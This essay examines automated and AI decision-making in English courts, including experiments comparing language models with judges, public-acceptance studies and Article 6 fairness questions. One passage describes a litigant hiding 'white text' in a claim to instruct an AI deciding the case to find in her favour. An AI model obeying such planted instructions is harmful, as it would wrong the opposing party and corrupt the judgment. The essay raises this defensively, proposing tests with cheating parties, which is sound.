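English courts already make some orders automatically. When a debtor needs to pay in instalments, a formula can set the payment plan. Court staff used to apply the formula by hand, but software now does it. *AI ‘can be a force for good’, says top judge* (Duncan, 2024) quotes Birss as saying that, as a safeguard, anyone unhappy with the order can apply to a judge. As far as Birss knew, the system had caused no difficulty and attracted little comment.

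Unlike a language model, a fixed formula always produces the same plan from the same income and expenses, and anyone can check the sum. The formula also settles only how the debtor will pay, not whether she owes the money. Still, the order binds her, and the size of the monthly payment may matter more to her than anything else in the case. In setting it, a judge might also want to show some of the mercy that Briggs and Sumption value.

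The lack of complaints is encouraging but doesn't prove that the plans are fair. As with German payment orders, some debtors may not understand that they can object. The court could learn more by comparing how many people keep up their payments under automatic plans and under plans set by a judge.

### Do machines decide as well as judges?

Vos acknowledges that most countries have not built or tested the programs he has in mind. The closest evidence comes from American experiments in which researchers gave general-purpose language models the same cases real judges had decided in earlier studies.

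Eric Posner and Shivam Saran published the first of these, *Judge AI*, in 2025. They reused an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a precedent either supported the lower court's decision or counted against it. Each judge saw only one.

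The precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 judges whose decisions Posner and Saran used for comparison. But they upheld one defendant's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than the other's, although the differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. The judges didn't mention these differences in their written reasons. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, generally followed the precedent and was not noticeably affected by sympathy for the defendant. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not get it to decide more like the judges.

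The model did better than the judges if a correct decision follows the law and ignores irrelevant facts about the defendant, but worse if the aim is to reproduce what experienced judges do. The judges can partly defend their decisions because the precedent was weak and they were entitled to give it little weight, but a gap of 45 points between two defendants with the same legal case is much harder to defend.

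Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. "Correct" here means the answer the researchers thought the legal rules required. In some versions, the judges applied a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been a reasonable use of discretion.

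These results should worry anyone who assumes that human judges apply the law reliably. They are weaker evidence about small claims, because the researchers supplied the facts and asked mainly a legal question, whereas in the café dispute the law is simple and the facts are contested. The judges also knew they were in a study and that nobody would go to prison or pay damages as a result.

A court could run a more useful test on finished small claims. Two judges and the program would each decide every file separately, without knowing the original result. If the judges agreed with each other in 80 files out of 100, a program that agreed with each of them in about 80 would be as close to the judges as they are to one another, and demanding 95 would make no sense. The most informative files would be those where both judges agree and the program doesn't. If, in those files, the program usually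 sided with the party who wrote more fluently, for example, the court would know not to use it for people who struggle to put their case in writing.

The test should also include parties who try to cheat. The 2025 guidance warns judges about "white text," which a computer can read but a person cannot see. A claimant could use it to hide an instruction to find in her favour, and a program that decides the case might follow it.

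### Will people accept the result?

Vos points out that people already accept some decisions by machines. He says eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. He also thinks young people care more about quick solutions than about courtrooms. Sumption predicts that people, at least those who lose, will not accept a machine's decision. Neither cites a study of how people react to machine judges.

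The eBay figure shows that people use the system, but not that they think it is fair. They can also go to court if eBay's answer is wrong, whereas a small dispute normally ends with a court's judgment.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked American adults to read about legal proceedings, ranging from a consumer dispute to criminal sentencing, and to rate how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

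Participants thought human judges were fairer, as Sumption would expect. But a hearing and an understandable decision both made the AI judge seem fairer, and with these features it could seem as fair as a human judge who lacked them. Participants seemed to prefer humans mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the judge had understood the person's point of view mattered less.

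The last finding is the most helpful to Vos. If people distrust machine judges mainly because they expect more mistakes, good evidence of accuracy could change their minds. Such evidence would not satisfy Sumption, or anyone who shares Fuller's view that a party should be able to persuade the person who decides, but the finding suggests that fewer members of the public hold that view than lawyers might think.

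Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found in 2023 that people considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for later stages of a judge's work. In the same year, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach published a study of policing, school admissions and refugee relocation. Participants rated procedures that combined a machine's prediction with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest, and decisions by a machine alone as the least fair.

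Those ratings support the judiciary's current approach, but only if the human involvement is real. Vos himself doubts that it will last. He says that a judge given 1,000 draft decisions by a program will eventually approve them for lack of time and money. Sales likewise warned that automation bias could gradually turn the human reviewer into a rubber stamp. Briggs asks whether a litigant gets the human judge she expects if the judge only reviews a draft. A court could therefore win public approval by promising careful review and then fail to provide it.

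All of these studies asked people about imaginary cases, whereas Sumption's claim is about people who have just lost, and Vos's is about people choosing between a free decision in minutes and a human decision after months. A pilot could test both by offering that choice to people with real claims. The court would record how many chose the program, and whether losing parties complied with its judgments as often as with a judge's.

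Such a pilot might attract few volunteers. A claimant who wants her money has good reason to choose the faster procedure, but a defendant who owes it may prefer to wait. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had the same problem at first. Vos may be wrong that consent will become automatic, even if he is right that the machine will be cheap and accurate. A court could charge defendants more for a human judge, but their consent would then be much less voluntary.

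### Can a machine be an "independent and impartial tribunal"?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 incorporates into British law, entitles everyone to a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law." The article applies to disputes over civil rights and obligations, including small claims. Vos thinks an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal, but acknowledges that others disagree. The European Court of Human Rights has not decided the question.

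Someone who disagrees with Vos could argue that a program is more impartial than a judge, because it has no ties to the parties, can't be bribed and has no career to advance. Posner and Saran's experiments give this some support, since GPT-4o's decisions were not swayed by the irrelevant facts that had influenced the judges. Vos also accepts that humans and language models are both prone to bias.

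Independence is harder to establish. In assessing it, the European Court of Human Rights looks at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. A program's supplier can change it with an update. Briggs notes that a few large companies, mainly American, own most of the platforms that provide AI legal services, and that these companies have no duty of loyalty to the UK. Judges, by contrast, take an oath to act without fear or favour. The state could build its own program, but the government is often a party to cases, so someone independent of ministers would have to control the updates.

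The word "tribunal" may be the biggest obstacle. In 2020, in a case about judges whom an Icelandic minister had appointed in breach of the rules, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to describe a program as having moral integrity. But the court had no reason to consider software, and a future court could read the passage as a general requirement or limit it to tribunals with human members.

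The requirement that the tribunal be "established by law" is easier to meet, because Parliament could pass a statute. Vos believes a statute is necessary anyway, because the right to a human judge is deeply entrenched. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the Convention, and someone who lost a case decided by the machine could complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

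One way to avoid the question is waiver. As Sales points out, the court in Strasbourg already allows people to give up some of their Article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and know what they are giving up. In 2018, in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland*, the court held that a speed skater who had to accept sports arbitration to compete professionally had not really had a choice, so the arbitration had to provide the guarantees of a fair hearing. A small business that can't wait two years for a judge might similarly argue that it had no real choice but to accept a machine that decides in two minutes, although the law would still formally offer it a human judge.

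The other route is to let a human court review the machine's decision. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an official who isn't fully independent may decide a planning dispute if a court with sufficient powers can review the decision. Sales suggests treating AI the same way, as a specialist that decides first. Nobody would then have to prove that a machine is a tribunal, because the human court would provide the fair hearing.

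The review would have to be more thorough than an ordinary appeal. The loser of a small claim in England normally needs permission to appeal, and appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, largely because the trial judge heard the witnesses. If a program had rejected the café owner's account of the phone call, no judge would have heard her, so an appeal judge would have no good reason to defer to the finding. She should be able to have a judge decide the dispute afresh without first showing that the program made a mistake.

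A right to a fresh decision could use up much of the time the program saves. Suppose the program decides 1,000 claims that would each have taken a judge two hours. If 100 losers ask for a fresh hearing, the judges need 200 hours instead of 2,000. If 700 ask, the judges need 1,400 hours, and most of the parties in the 1,000 claims have gone through two procedures. A fee would discourage hopeless requests, but it would also discourage people with good cases and little money.

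Briggs doubts that judges would develop or even keep their skills if they mainly reviewed a machine's work. Fresh hearings would give them more practice than approving drafts, but they would no longer see the ordinary claims they need to see to learn what an unusual one looks like. A court that adopted Sales's model could send a random share of new claims straight to a judge. This would keep judges in practice and give the court a continuing supply of human decisions to check the program against.
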